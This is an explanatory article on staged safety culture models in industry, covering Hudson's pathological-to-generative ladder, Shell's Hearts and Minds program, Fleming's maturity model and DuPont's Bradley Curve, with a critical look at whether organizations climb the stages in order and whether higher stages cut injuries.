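# Safety culture maturity ladders and staged development models

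## What safety culture is and what a staged model of it claims

Safety culture is the set of shared values, beliefs and working practices that determine how an organization treats safety. Managers and inspectors of refineries, reactors, railways and hospitals use the idea to explain aspects of safety that equipment and written rules do not. A staged model, often drawn as a ladder, sorts safety cultures into ranked stages that also serve as a path of development, from not caring about safety to building it into all of an organization's work. Companies, consultants and regulators have used such ladders since the 1990s to rate workplaces and plan improvements.

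### Where the term came from

The phrase "safety culture" entered nuclear safety in 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in a summary report on that year's Chernobyl accident. The group expanded on it in 1988, in a set of basic safety principles for power plants. The agency's director general admitted in the foreword to the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) that neither report had settled what the term meant and that there was too little guidance on how to assess it.

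Writers referred more loosely to lax safety cultures slightly earlier. *Navigating the Safety Culture Construct* (Cooper, 2016) traces this usage to press coverage of the December 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. At that time, writers used the phrase mainly to suggest that some nations respect safety less than others.

The advisory group's 1991 definition is still the usual starting point. It defines safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues, as the top priority, get "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reprints, covers protection and safety in general rather than only at nuclear plants. Many others have written their own definitions, and Cooper cites a 2014 count of 51 separate ones.

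The 1991 definition sets a standard of excellence, so on a strict reading an organization that neglects safety has no safety culture at all. A ladder needs a broader sense, in which every organization has some kind of safety culture, including those at the bottom stage. The Leiden psychologist Patrick Hudson notes both senses in *Safety Culture*, a paper he gave in December 1999, and keeps the strict one for organizations in the upper part of his ladder.

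The definition also doesn't distinguish degrees of safety culture. The advisory group expected readers to object that they already did all this, so it added an appendix of questions organizations could ask themselves. Such questions can reveal gaps, but a manager can't use them to tell a bad plant from a mediocre one, or to decide what a mediocre one should do next. Staged models are an attempt to make both possible.

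### Climate, and two kinds of safety

Cooper distinguishes safety culture, the lasting way an organization handles safety, from safety climate, which is what its members think of safety right now. Climate is usually measured with an employee questionnaire. A popular new manager might improve the climate within a month without changing the culture. Most ladders are about culture, though the people who apply them often rely on questionnaires.

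Personal safety means preventing everyday injuries to individual workers, such as the slips, trips, falls, burns and cuts listed in *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez et al., 2011). Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions and toxic releases.

An organization can be good at personal safety and bad at process safety. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) states that an accident at BP's Texas City refinery on March 23, 2005 caused 15 deaths and more than 170 injuries. BP had cut its personal injury rates considerably in the preceding years. According to Uchenna Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken those falling rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

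The figure that companies most often quote is the recordable injury rate:

recordable injury rate = (recordable injuries × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 employees work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the rate is roughly the yearly number of injuries per 100 full-time workers. In the Bureau's example, which counts illnesses as well as injuries, a manufacturer with 7 cases in 400,000 hours has a rate of 3.5. Explosions are so rare that in almost any year the cases are falls, cuts and strains. A refinery could halve its rate by providing better gloves and clearing walkways, without repairing a corroded pipe.

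### How a staged model is built

A staged model has a ranked set of stages, usually five, and a set of dimensions, which are the separate aspects of safety to rate, such as incident reporting or contractor management. The stages run across the top of a grid and the dimensions run down the side. Each cell holds a descriptor, a short text on what that dimension looks like at that stage. Goncalves Filho and Waterson (2018), in *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, reviewed 41 publications on such models and found this layout common to them.

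Hudson's 1999 grid, which he made for the oil and gas industry, has five dimensions and five stages, hence 25 cells. Here are six of them, condensed:

| Dimension | Pathological | Calculative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Nobody passes on information about safety, and nobody asks for it. | Managers produce many graphs and statistics but do not follow them up. Workers hear little back. | Managers and workers talk as partners. Safety comes up in ordinary meetings, so nobody needs special ones. |
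| Working behavior | The workplace is messy and dangerous. Managers neither know nor care. | The workplace is clean and tidy. Managers care but do not always know what is going on. | Workers arrange their own workplace. Managers know and care, and they pass on what they learn to other sites. |

To rate a workplace, people who know it read across each row and choose the cell that best describes it. Their choices can fall in different columns. A plant might be calculative in its communication and generative in its working behavior, so the first result is a profile. Calling the whole plant "calculative" requires averaging the choices or making a judgment.

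A site may not have a single profile. *Towards a Mature Safety Culture* (Lardner, Fleming and Joyner, 2001) describes a trial at BP's Dalmeny and Hound Point site in Scotland, which pumps crude oil onto tankers for export. About 75 people, three quarters of the workforce, attended two-hour workshops and rated the site on ten dimensions. Most dimensions came out at level 3 of 5, moving towards 4, but the craft and marine teams rated the site lower than the other groups did. Lardner and colleagues treat this disagreement as useful because it allowed managers to fit their plans to each group. It also means that "level 3" summarised several views, some of which differed widely.

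### Two roots and four ladders

Goncalves Filho and Waterson trace the staged models to two sources, one in quality management and one in the study of organizations.

Philip Crosby, a writer on quality management, published a grid in 1979 to describe how companies handle quality. He held that they go through five stages: uncertainty, awakening, enlightenment, wisdom and certainty. The grid's rows covered topics such as management's understanding of quality, how the company dealt with problems, and the cost of quality as a percentage of sales. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University adapted the grid for software in 1986 and developed it into the capability maturity model, which has its own five levels. Mark Fleming then applied that design to safety in a model for Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

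The second source of the staged model is Ron Westrum's typology of organizations, published in 1993. Westrum sorted organizations by how they handle information, especially unwelcome information. In a pathological organization, people hide unwelcome information and punish whoever reports it. In a bureaucratic one, they tolerate the person who reports it but may ignore the report, and in a generative one, they actively look for such information.

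Westrum's scheme sorts organizations into types but does not require them to pass through the types in order. Under it, a new chief could turn a pathological organization directly into a generative one. Hudson nevertheless credits Westrum with describing a natural progression of cultures. Working partly with Westrum, he renamed the bureaucratic type "calculative" and added a reactive stage below it and a proactive stage above it. The resulting ladder has five stages, which are pathological (indifference to safety), reactive (action after accidents), calculative (formal systems and statistics), proactive (a search for trouble before it arrives), and generative (safety as part of all work). Of the 41 publications in Goncalves Filho and Waterson's review, 28 used models based on Westrum's types and six used models based on the software levels.

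The chemical company DuPont developed a fourth ladder, the Bradley Curve, in 1995. Its stages describe who takes responsibility for safety: at first hardly anyone, then supervisors through rules, then each worker, and finally the team.

| Westrum (1993) | Bradley Curve (1995) | Hudson (1999) | Fleming (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Reactive | Pathological | Emerging |
| – | Reactive | Reactive | Managing |
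| Bureaucratic | Dependent | Calculative | Involving |
| – | Independent | Proactive | Cooperating |
| Generative | Interdependent | Generative | Continually improving |

The rows are approximate. Westrum's types are beside the stages Hudson derived from them, and the lowest Bradley stage covers two rows because it includes both fatalism about accidents and a habit of acting only after they happen. *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health* (Curti, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) instead aligns the same four models by rank alone, counting from the bottom. This puts Westrum's highest type, generative, beside calculative, the middle stage of Hudson's ladder.

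Fleming's column is the loosest fit. It matches his levels to Hudson's by rank, since both models have five, but organizations at his second level, "managing", define safety as keeping to rules and procedures. That sounds more like Hudson's third stage, calculative, than his second, reactive. So a plant that scores 2 on one ladder and 3 on another may not have changed, and the two assessors may agree about its condition.

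### Four claims in one

Someone who draws a ladder and recommends climbing it is committed to four separate claims.

1. *Description*: the stages mark real differences between organizations.
2. *Order*: organizations pass through the stages in sequence.
3. *Movement*: organizations can climb the stages by deliberate effort.
4. *Outcome*: a higher stage brings fewer accidents.

Hudson makes all four claims in the 1999 paper. Each can be true even if the next is false, though they are easy to treat as a single claim.

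Suppose a company owns twenty refineries. Two teams of assessors rate them separately and agree on which are reactive, which calculative and which proactive, so the differences are real. But several refineries went from reactive to proactive within two years of getting a new manager, without ever being calculative. In this case, the stages accurately describe how the refineries differ, but the claim that refineries pass through every stage in order is false.

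Even if every refinery that moved up did so one stage at a time, the rises might have followed new owners or new laws, and improvement programs might have had no effect. The claim that the stages come in order would then be true, but the claim that programs can move a company through them would be false. Lardner and colleagues compare the growth of a safety culture to that of a child, meaning that each age calls for a different kind of help. But children crawl before they walk with or without a program, so the comparison doesn't show that programs move companies up. The safety researcher Andrew Hale, whom Goncalves Filho and Waterson quote, said in 2006 that the field knew "little or nothing" about whether companies could climb the scale at all.

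Suppose now that the programs work. A refinery moves from reactive to proactive, with managers walking the site and workers reporting near misses. Its most dangerous fault is a relief valve too small for the vessel it protects, a design error that happens not to come up in any of the new conversations. The movement claim is then true, but the outcome claim is false, at least for process safety, because the refinery has moved up the ladder without reducing its risk of an explosion.

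The claim that organizations at higher stages have better safety outcomes is the ladder's main selling point, and also the easiest to test badly. Refineries at higher stages might have fewer accidents because they are richer and can pay for both newer equipment and culture programs. Injury counts can also overstate improvements in safety. Hudson reports in *Safety Management and Safety Culture* that a considerable part of one company's fall in lost-time injuries (those that keep a person off work) came from moving injured people to restricted duties.

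Comparing levels with accident rates can also be circular. The *Safety Culture ToolKit* from RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, lists an accident rate near the industry average as one sign of the second-lowest level of Fleming's model. If assessors use the accident rate to choose the level, a later finding that levels correlate with accident rates is worth very little.

The Dalmeny trial is a favorable case study, but it supports only some of a staged model's claims. Staff placed their site on the grid, which is mild support for the claim that the model describes real sites, though nobody checked whether outsiders would have placed it in the same cells. Three months after the project ended, the site's manager, Phil Joyner, found that staff were sending in about three near-miss reports a day through a system they had designed themselves, and that shift safety teams, dormant for years, were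 active again. These changes probably give some support to the claim that deliberate effort can move a site to a higher stage, although the paper gives no second rating. Joyner was also a co-author, and Lardner worked for the consultancy that owned the trademark on the method. The trial cannot show whether sites pass through the stages in order, because it produced only one rating, and the paper gives no accident figures from before or after.

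## The five-stage ladder from pathological to generative and the case for climbing it in order

Hudson (2007) wrote that the oil and gas industry had by then accepted his ladder as its standard. His paper, *Implementing a safety culture in a major multi-national*, describes how Shell used the ladder. In earlier papers he explained why he thought a company must climb it one stage at a time, and his reasons are specific enough to test.

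### The five stages

In a pathological company, managers put accidents down to the stupidity, inattention or willfulness of their workers. Orders from the top are about production, with "and be safe" added as an afterthought. Hudson gives the example of Townsend Thoresen, whose ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Workers in such a company may still want to do a good job, but according to the Energy Institute's *What is safety culture?*, a good job there means hiding safety concerns and keeping production going. (The institute is a professional body that now publishes the culture tools Shell developed.)

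A reactive company takes safety seriously once something has gone wrong. Its managers can't understand why workers ignore instructions. They also spend a lot of time arguing about how to reclassify accidents, according to *Hearts and Minds Programmes the Road Map to Improved HSE Culture* (Holstvoogd, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2006), a paper by four Shell employees and Hudson. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017), which reports Hudson's later views, says the reactive stage can be a passing phase in a company that is otherwise pathological.

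A calculative company manages safety through systems. It collects data, runs audits, and uses risk assessments and cost-benefit calculations to justify its safety spending. It may have an impressive safety record, but Hudson sees a danger that people will follow the procedures mechanically. He told an Australian audience that handing in more than 100 safety job cards a day had not helped the 110 staff on the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

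In a proactive company, managers try to work out what might go wrong next. Workers start to take part, and line managers take over much of what the safety department used to do, leaving a smaller department that mainly gives advice. Senior managers still drive the effort and still favor statistics.

At the generative stage, nobody treats safety as a separate subject. People there have what Hudson calls "chronic unease", so a long run without accidents makes them wonder what they have missed. He equates the stage with the "high reliability organizations" that researchers at Berkeley had studied in military and civil operations, including aircraft carriers. He also thinks generative organizations are hard to imitate because each arranges itself around its own tasks, whereas calculative companies are all much alike. This variety makes it awkward to describe every generative company in the top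 column of a single grid.

### One accident at five stages

Suppose a fitter breaks a hand while changing a pump seal. The table below follows the news of that injury up the ladder. It draws on Hudson's table for the 1999 Siena workshop and on OGP's *A guide to selecting appropriate tools to improve HSE culture* (2010), which the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers wrote with Hudson's help. ("HSE" in these titles stands for health, safety and environment.)

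| Stage | What follows the injury |
|---|---|
| Pathological | Managers find the fitter at fault and look no further. They record what the law requires, and nobody else hears about it. |
| Reactive | Safety becomes a hot topic. Managers say the fitter should have followed the procedure, and they rewrite it to prevent a repeat. The workforce thinks they are overreacting. |
| Calculative | The injury becomes a point on a graph. Action comes late, and the company saves its in-depth analysis for accidents that were major or could have been. |
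| Proactive | Managers go out and discuss the injury, and workers ask for enough detail to understand why it happened. Investigators look for failures in the management system. |
| Generative | Workers identify the underlying fault, and managers have the job of fixing it. They pass the lesson on to other sites. |

As a company climbs the ladder, it comes to attribute the injury to the organization rather than the fitter, and it becomes willing to study smaller and smaller events. These changes can happen separately. For example, a plant could investigate every near miss and still conclude each time that somebody was careless.

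The step from reactive to calculative is also a smaller improvement than the ladder implies. The reactive company at least rewrites its procedure, whereas the calculative one files the injury and may do nothing for months. The next fitter who changes that seal might be safer at the reactive company. Hudson ranks the calculative company higher because it has systems that it could one day use well.

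### Who wrote the descriptors

A 2011 briefing note from the Energy Institute traces the five-stage description to a workshop of the producers' association. Hudson wrote that his Siena table had served as "a reliable discrimination test", meaning people could use it to tell companies apart, but he gave no figures in his paper.

Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and Hudson built a fuller version, which they published in 2006 as *A framework for understanding the development of organisational safety culture*. In interviews, they asked 26 senior oil company executives what a company would look like at each of the five stages, then condensed the answers into short descriptors. Some descriptors covered concrete matters, such as audits, and others covered less tangible ones, such as the balance between safety and profit. The version Shell used had 18 dimensions with one descriptor for each stage, making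 90 in total.

One strength of the method is that the descriptors are in the industry's own language, so people in a workshop can recognize their own site in them. But the interviews can't show that the five stages exist, because the researchers supplied the stages and the executives described them. If the researchers had asked about four or seven stages, they would presumably have got four or seven sets of descriptions. The executives were also describing their industry from senior positions, although *Investigating employee perceptions of a framework of safety culture maturity* (Hudson, Parker and Lawrie, 2006) later tested the framework with employees.

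The choice of dimensions also mattered. The Energy Institute's *Understanding your HSE culture*, the workshop booklet based on the ladder, had 18 dimensions from 2004 until a 2018 edition raised the number to 23. The institute says the older edition did not really focus on process safety, so a refinery could rate itself generative in a workshop that hardly covered the risk of explosions. The 2018 edition added questions on maintenance, operational safety and barriers, the safeguards between a hazard and an accident.

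The new edition also revised many descriptors, particularly for the higher stages, because the institute decided the old ones did not reflect how companies at those stages behave. A site that used both editions might therefore have dropped a stage even if its practices had not changed.

### Why Shell wanted culture change

Before 1985, Shell's injury rates were no better than the industry average, according to Hudson. The company then drew on DuPont's experience to write eleven principles of "enhanced safety management", such as committed leadership and the investigation of accidents. Its rates improved sharply in 1986. Hudson later criticized the principles for listing sensible things to do without explaining how to do them.

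Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, called for companies to manage safety systematically and to prove it in a document called a safety case. Shell listed its hazards, assessed them, decided how to control them, and planned what to do if the controls failed. Accident rates across the industry fell from 1989 onwards. Hudson says readers can infer from a graph of these rates that management systems had an effect, but that the graph doesn't prove it.

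Shell's incident rates then leveled off. Lardner and colleagues describe a similar plateau across safety-critical industries and conclude, as Shell did, that engineering and then management systems had reduced accidents, but any further progress would have to come from people. They cite estimates that human factors account for 80 to 90 percent of industrial accidents.

That reasoning is plausible but incomplete. Rates can also level off because the systems exist on paper and nobody uses them properly, so the remedy might be better systems. An accident that investigators attribute to human error may also have an engineering solution, such as a guard that keeps hands out of the machine. Still, Shell had a practical reason to try something new, and it asked for a workforce that would be "intrinsically motivated" to work safely. Hudson and his colleagues reviewed the research on motivation and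 turned the request into a program to develop an advanced safety culture. Shell called the program Hearts and Minds.

### How a company is meant to climb

Hudson took his theory of change from research on addiction. The psychologists James Prochaska and Carlo DiClemente had described how people give up smoking, drinking or overeating in five phases. Smokers in the first phase, precontemplation, do not think about quitting. In contemplation they accept that they could quit, but do nothing. In preparation they take small steps, such as no longer keeping cigarettes at home, and often relapse. In the action phase they quit, and in maintenance they try not to start again. They can slip back from any later phase, but never to precontemplation, because they can't forget that change is possible.

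A company in precontemplation believes that its accident record is as good as the business allows. Hudson expanded the five phases into 14 steps while working for Shell. The first six come before anyone writes a plan. People must learn that something better exists, want it, believe that it makes sense for them, believe that they can reach it, hear about others who have done it, and form their own picture of the result. Three planning steps follow, then three action steps and two maintenance steps. Hudson put so many steps at the start because companies usually skip them. Senior managers or consultants draw up a plan and hand it down to people who never saw the need for it.

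A company repeats this cycle for each stage it climbs, so the change model and the ladder together form a spiral. The model's 14 steps describe how to make one move but don't specify the order of the stages, so a company could in principle follow all 14 while aiming two stages up.

The program begins with a workshop in which up to 20 people from different parts of a site rate it against the descriptors, then discuss its weaknesses and what to do about them. Other booklets deal with particular problems, such as rule-breaking, poor supervision, unsafe driving and missed hazards. Shell designed the materials so that a site's staff could run the sessions without consultants. As Holstvoogd and colleagues explain, people are more likely to accept solutions they work out for themselves, and those solutions will suit the local culture.

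Managers have their own tool, "Seeing yourself as others see you", an upward appraisal in which subordinates rate how committed to safety their managers appear to be. Contractors can also use it to rate their clients. The tool is based on the idea that workers respond to the commitment they perceive, which may be much less than the manager intends.

Shell also tried spreading the program in an unusual way, which it called "pull" as opposed to "push". It had no formal rollout and asked nobody for an action plan. It made the brochures attractive and the exercises short enough to fit into existing meetings, so nobody needed a budget or permission to try one. Shell companies and contractors requested well over 40,000 brochures. But by 2006 some parts of Shell had begun to push the program, and in his 2007 paper Hudson describes the eventual approach as a mixture of top-down and bottom-up. He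 adds that large organizations find it hard to give up command and control.

The pull approach fits the theory, since no manager can order people to believe something. But it also meant that the first sites to use the tools were those where somebody already wanted to improve. That makes it harder to tell what the tools achieved, and Holstvoogd and colleagues concede that much of the evidence was anecdotal. Sites at the bottom of the ladder also get little help, because a pathological site is unlikely to request the tools. The Energy Institute's *How to improve safety culture* warns that a company without a safety management system may not be ready for culture change.

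### The argument against skipping a stage

Hudson writes cautiously that it "appears logical, at least" that a company cannot go straight from reactive to proactive, if only because a proactive culture includes systems typical of a calculative one.

1. A proactive culture includes the systems of a calculative one, such as audits, hazard registers and incident databases.
2. A company cannot use these systems until it has them.
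3. A company that has the systems, but is not yet proactive, is calculative.
4. So every company that becomes proactive has been calculative first.

The first premise is reasonable. Someone who wants to anticipate accidents needs records of hazards and past incidents. The second is true by definition.

The third premise is doubtful, because a company might be proactive from the moment it has the systems. A new manager might install a reporting system and follow up every report from the first week. More importantly, "calculative" in Hudson's table means more than having systems. It also means statistics without follow-up, procedures that people read once, and managers who believe that all is well despite evidence to the contrary. A company doesn't have to go through that to acquire a hazard register. The argument shows that the systems must come before a proactive culture or arrive with it,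 but not that the company must have a calculative culture first.

Hudson himself gives a good counterexample. Shell found it hard to write a safety management system for an existing business, which had to examine everything it took for granted, but easy to write one for a new venture, where Shell would define the system first and run the rest of the business from it. Such a venture had calculative systems on its first day, before it had any accidents to react to, so it seems never to have been reactive.

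He could reply that a new venture inherits its culture from Shell, whose people had climbed the lower stages elsewhere. That is probably true, but if people bring their culture with them, a backward company might also skip a stage by hiring enough managers from a better one.

The argument is weaker still at the two ends of the ladder. At the bottom, Hudson says going directly from pathological to calculative is "probably impossible", but gives no separate reason. Yet he also says a regulator can force a company to adopt procedures. After Piper Alpha, the law required offshore operators in Britain to have safety management systems, regardless of their previous attitude to safety.

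Hudson writes that companies at the generative stage often have to drop the specialized safety staff and extensive systems that got them there. If a generative company can do without these, perhaps a small one could become generative without ever having them. Hudson thinks small organizations do reach the higher stages more easily. He would add that they still need some systematic way of managing hazards, though a much lighter one than Shell's.

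Another argument for climbing the ladder in order is that people build on the skills and beliefs they gained at earlier stages. People who have learned to investigate injuries properly can go on to investigate near misses. Hudson thinks that following procedures prepares people to believe in safety for its own sake, and that the move from proactive to generative involves ideas that make no sense to people at lower stages. This argument is better than the one about systems because culture is largely a matter of how people think.

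But the case for climbing the ladder in order depends on what people learn at each stage, and a calculative company may teach the wrong lessons. If the Deepwater Horizon's crew filled in their cards out of habit, they were learning that safety is paperwork. Hudson himself says that the calculative stage is comfortable and hard to leave. For some companies, it might delay the next stage more than it prepares them for it.

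Others have made the claim more strongly or more weakly than Hudson did. The Energy Institute's 2011 briefing note states that it is "difficult or impossible to skip levels". Lardner and colleagues say only that trying to skip one is not advisable, which assumes that a company could do it, though perhaps not well.

The producers' association also claims that no tool works unless the organization is ready for it, which is easier to defend. Open reporting of near misses, for example, depends on workers trusting that nobody will punish them. Where they lack that trust, the association's guide suggests confidential reporting, in which one trusted person knows who made the report. (The association, now called IOGP, has since withdrawn the guide.) This advice is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the ladder, because a manager can find out whether workers are afraid to report without knowing what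 stage the company has reached.

### Fleming's model

Mark Fleming, whose model for Britain's Health and Safety Executive dates from the same period, also has companies progress through five levels in order. He drafted it from research on safety culture and on maturity models, then tested the draft in interviews with safety experts, managers, safety representatives and frontline staff. The model names a task for each move:

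| Level | Typical view of accidents | Task for reaching the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Many are unavoidable. | Develop management commitment. |
| 2. Managing | They are preventable, and most are the fault of frontline staff. | Recognize the importance of frontline staff and develop personal responsibility. |
| 3. Involving | They have many causes, often including management decisions. | Engage all staff, so that they cooperate and commit to improving safety. |
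| 4. Cooperating | The root causes are likely to lie in management decisions. | Become consistent and fight complacency. |
| 5. Continually improving | The next one could be close, even after years without any. | – |

The views of accidents come mostly from RSSB's *5 levels of safety culture*. As on Hudson's ladder, blame moves from the worker to the organization.

Unlike Hudson's model, Fleming's has entry conditions. A company should use it only if it already has an adequate safety management system, complies with health and safety law, and technical failures don't cause most of its accidents. Every company on Fleming's ladder therefore has its systems before it starts, so the need for systems can't be the reason not to skip levels. Lardner and colleagues give another reason, that each level builds on the strengths of the one before and removes its weaknesses. The need for committed managers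 before anything else is clear, but it's harder to see why those managers must spend time blaming frontline staff for accidents before they can start to involve them.

The condition about technical failures is also weaker than it appears. A refinery with badly corroded pipes could meet it, because most refinery accidents are minor injuries.

RSSB lists years without a recordable accident as a feature of level 5, the top level, but small sites can achieve this more easily than large ones. Suppose a depot with 20 full-time workers and a refinery with 2,000 have the same recordable injury rate, 1 per 100 workers a year. Over three years, the expected number of injuries is 0.6 at the depot and 60 at the refinery. If injuries happen independently, the chance of having none is e^(−0.6), or about 55 percent, at the depot and practically zero at the refinery. The depot would therefore probably meet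 this part of level 5 by luck, but the refinery would have to be far safer than the depot to meet it.

The ten dimensions have changed too. The original list included trust between managers and frontline staff, shared perceptions of safety, job satisfaction and safety training. The later list in Flight Safety Australia replaces these with supervision, risk-taking behavior, contractor management and competency. The newer dimensions are probably easier for an assessor to observe. But the loss of trust as a separate dimension is surprising, since Hudson's diagrams present growing trust and better-informed people as the two things that move a company up the ladder.

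### Slipping back

Hudson says a company can fall back to an earlier stage, which he calls reversion, and he thinks the usual cause is success. Once injuries have dropped, managers decide that the problem is solved and cut back the work that reduced them. If they then act only after accidents, a company that was close to becoming proactive can end up back at the reactive stage.

Failure can have the same effect if managers respond to a bad year by bringing back methods that used to work. The departure of the one senior person who championed the change can too. Culture takes years to change, and Hudson warns that new habits are fragile until people have absorbed them.

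He also explains why insiders may not notice the decline. Every company above the pathological stage says that it values safety, and it keeps saying so as it slides down the ladder. It abandons beliefs and everyday practices, and managers can defend each cut by pointing to values that haven't changed. Mission statements are therefore nearly worthless to an assessor as evidence of a company's stage.

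Reversion is real, and it fits what most people have seen of workplace campaigns. But Hudson's explanation of it makes the ladder harder to refute. When a company that has struggled to become proactive slides back, he takes this as proof that its top managers' beliefs had never really changed, which implies that the company was never truly proactive. After any disaster, a defender of the ladder can say either that the company had reverted or that its earlier rating was too generous, and still claim that higher stages are safer. Only a rating recorded before the accident and not revised afterwards can guard against this.

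### Regulators as a help and then a hindrance

Hudson thinks law and inspection push companies up the first stages. Pathological companies respond only to threats, if they respond at all, and legal requirements can make a company build the systems that define the calculative stage.

He argues that the same requirements later hold companies back. The law may forbid a company to replace a thick manual with a short one that its workers wrote, or to shrink its safety department because line managers now do the job. Inspectors tend to enforce the letter of the law and may discourage an experiment even if it would probably improve safety.

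His simplest remedy is "goal-setting" regulation, of the kind Cullen extended after Piper Alpha, in which the law sets the goal and each company chooses how to reach it. He would go further and have regulators act as enforcers towards backward companies and as facilitators towards advanced ones. Inspectors would examine a company's culture more than its detailed activities and visit advanced companies less often. Under such a regime, which he admitted did not exist, a company that met low standards might attract more attention than one that aimed very high and fell short.

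Inspecting advanced companies less often makes some sense, since inspectors have limited time and should spend it where the danger is greatest. But inspectors would have to tell an advanced company from one that only looks advanced, and the proposal gives every company a reason to look advanced. Hudson describes managers in a calculative company as sincerely believing that they are doing well, so inspectors can't rely on managers' confidence. Injury figures aren't a safe substitute either. BP's injury rates fell in the years before 2005, which would have given an inspector good reason to visit Texas City less often.

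## DuPont's Bradley Curve and the case that culture stage drives injury rates

The Bradley Curve plots injury rates against four stages of safety culture. The injury rate falls from the first stage to the last, where it almost reaches zero. DuPont drew the curve for its own plants in the 1990s and has used it with paying clients since 1995, along with a survey that people at thousands of sites have filled in.

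### How DuPont came to draw it

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes the curve's origin in detail in *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019). In the 1990s, some DuPont sites had many recordable injuries and others had few. The company's chairman set up the Discovery Team to find out how to improve all of them, with zero incidents as the eventual goal. The team reported that the sites with the best records followed DuPont's safety principles more widely. At the sites with the most injuries, it found uncommitted managers, poor communication and inconsistent leadership. Verlon Bradley, who managed the plant in Beaumont, Texas, worked with the team to turn these findings into the curve.

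Comparing sites within one company was sensible because they shared an owner and corporate principles, so these could not explain why their injury rates differed. But the team started with the injury records and then looked for explanations, and managers at a plant with many injuries can easily seem uncommitted to someone who already knows the figures.

The names of the last three stages (dependent, independent and interdependent) match those in Stephen Covey's self-help book *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*, as the trade website HSE Blog points out in *Bradley Curve*. Covey used them to describe how a person matures from relying on others to self-reliance and then to cooperation. A workplace need not develop in that order. For example, the crew of a fishing boat may look out for one another from their first day at sea, even if some of them are careless about their own safety.

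According to Goncalves Filho and Waterson, Mark Fleming examined the Bradley Curve when he developed his own five-level model, so the two are not independent discoveries of the same progression.

### Four stages and a falling line

This is how DuPont describes the stages on its website, with some details from a 2012 conference talk by Rosanne Danner, a managing director in its consulting business, which EHS Today's *NSC 2012* (2012) covered:

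| Stage | Who takes responsibility for safety | Typical attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Nobody in particular | Accidents are a matter of luck. Changes often wait until something has happened. |
| Dependent | Managers and supervisors | Safety means following other people's rules. Managers think it would be manageable if only everyone obeyed. |
| Independent | Each worker | Safety is personal, and workers believe that their own actions make a difference. |
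| Interdependent | The team | People look after each other and challenge risky work. They think zero injuries is attainable. |

Simon Herriott (2013), writing for DuPont in *The ROI of Safety*, describes the same progression as a change in motivation, in which workers follow the rules at first because they have to and later because they choose to.

The falling line can be read as a comparison between sites (interdependent sites have fewer injuries than reactive ones) or as a forecast for a single site (it will have fewer injuries if it moves to the right). Clients pay for the forecast, which DuPont makes when it claims that an organization can "predictably reduce workforce injuries" by strengthening its culture. But the comparison could be correct and the forecast wrong if sites differ for reasons that a culture program can't change.

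### From survey answers to a place on the curve

DuPont places a site on the curve using its Safety Perception Survey. A safety consultant who had been a DuPont executive wrote the survey, and DuPont bought it in 2000. It has 24 multiple-choice questions on leadership, organizational structure, and processes and actions. Everyone from hourly workers to managers can answer them.

Since 2007 DuPont has converted the survey answers into a score called Relative Culture Strength. According to the CSB, the score compares a site's answers with a benchmark that DuPont set in 2008 from the best and worst sites surveyed. A site that scores 80 or more is "World Class", and the lower categories are Excellence, Skill, Awareness and Fundamentals. Consultants use the score to place the site on the curve.

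The definition of the World Class category already includes the causal link that DuPont's data are supposed to demonstrate. To fit it, an organization must be ahead of the rest of its industry on safety because of its attention to safety, its leaders and the way it is organized. Yet a site gets into the category through its employees' answers to 24 questions, which can't establish that it leads its industry or why.

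### The evidence DuPont offers

DuPont reports that a 2009 study by its consultants found a "direct correlation" between the strength of an organization's safety culture and its injury rate. The study used 427,000 survey responses from more than 1,800 sites in 64 industries and 41 countries. By the time of a DuPont webinar advertised in Occupational Health & Safety (2011), the company had more than 620,000 responses from over 3,300 sites. Herriott called the correlation with safety performance "strong". The CSB reprinted a DuPont chart, based on 169,000 surveys, that shows the median injury rate and the range of the middle half of the data for each score category.

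The database has kept growing under dss+, the consultancy that succeeded DuPont's safety consulting business. dss+ (2025) reports that it holds more than 5.5 million responses from over 10,000 locations in 45 countries. The consultancy still plots clients' results on the curve and claims that injury rates approach zero in a mature culture.

The data are substantial, and the case for the curve is better than its critics sometimes allow. The data cover so many countries that one nation's habits are unlikely to explain the pattern. The survey includes shop-floor workers, so the score doesn't depend only on what managers think of themselves. The proposed mechanism is also believable, because 50 workers can watch each other when one supervisor can't watch them all at once.

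The number of responses makes the evidence sound larger than it is. Each injury rate describes a whole site, and the 2009 study had about 237 responses per site. More responses from one site make its score more precise, but they don't add another site to the comparison. Still, 1,800 sites would be plenty if DuPont had reliable injury rates for all of them.

Neither Herriott nor DuPont's website gives a correlation coefficient, the number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two things vary together. Without one, "strong" is vague. Culture scores would account for 25 percent of the variation in injury rates between sites if the coefficient were −0.5, and 81 percent if it were −0.9.

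### Which sites, and who checked

Most of the sites were in the data because their companies had hired DuPont or bought its survey, which could bias the correlation in either direction. For example, if companies hire consultants when they have either a weak culture or many injuries, clients with a strong culture would tend to have many injuries, since otherwise they wouldn't have hired one. The data would then understate the benefit of culture.

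DuPont also included "best" and "worst" performing organizations, which could instead make the correlation look stronger. Suppose the true correlation across all sites is −0.3, and both measures follow a bell curve. A study that used only the 10% of sites with the lowest injury rates and the 10% with the highest would find a correlation of about −0.5. DuPont's study was not limited to such extremes, so the effect would be smaller, but its size depends on how many of them the study included.

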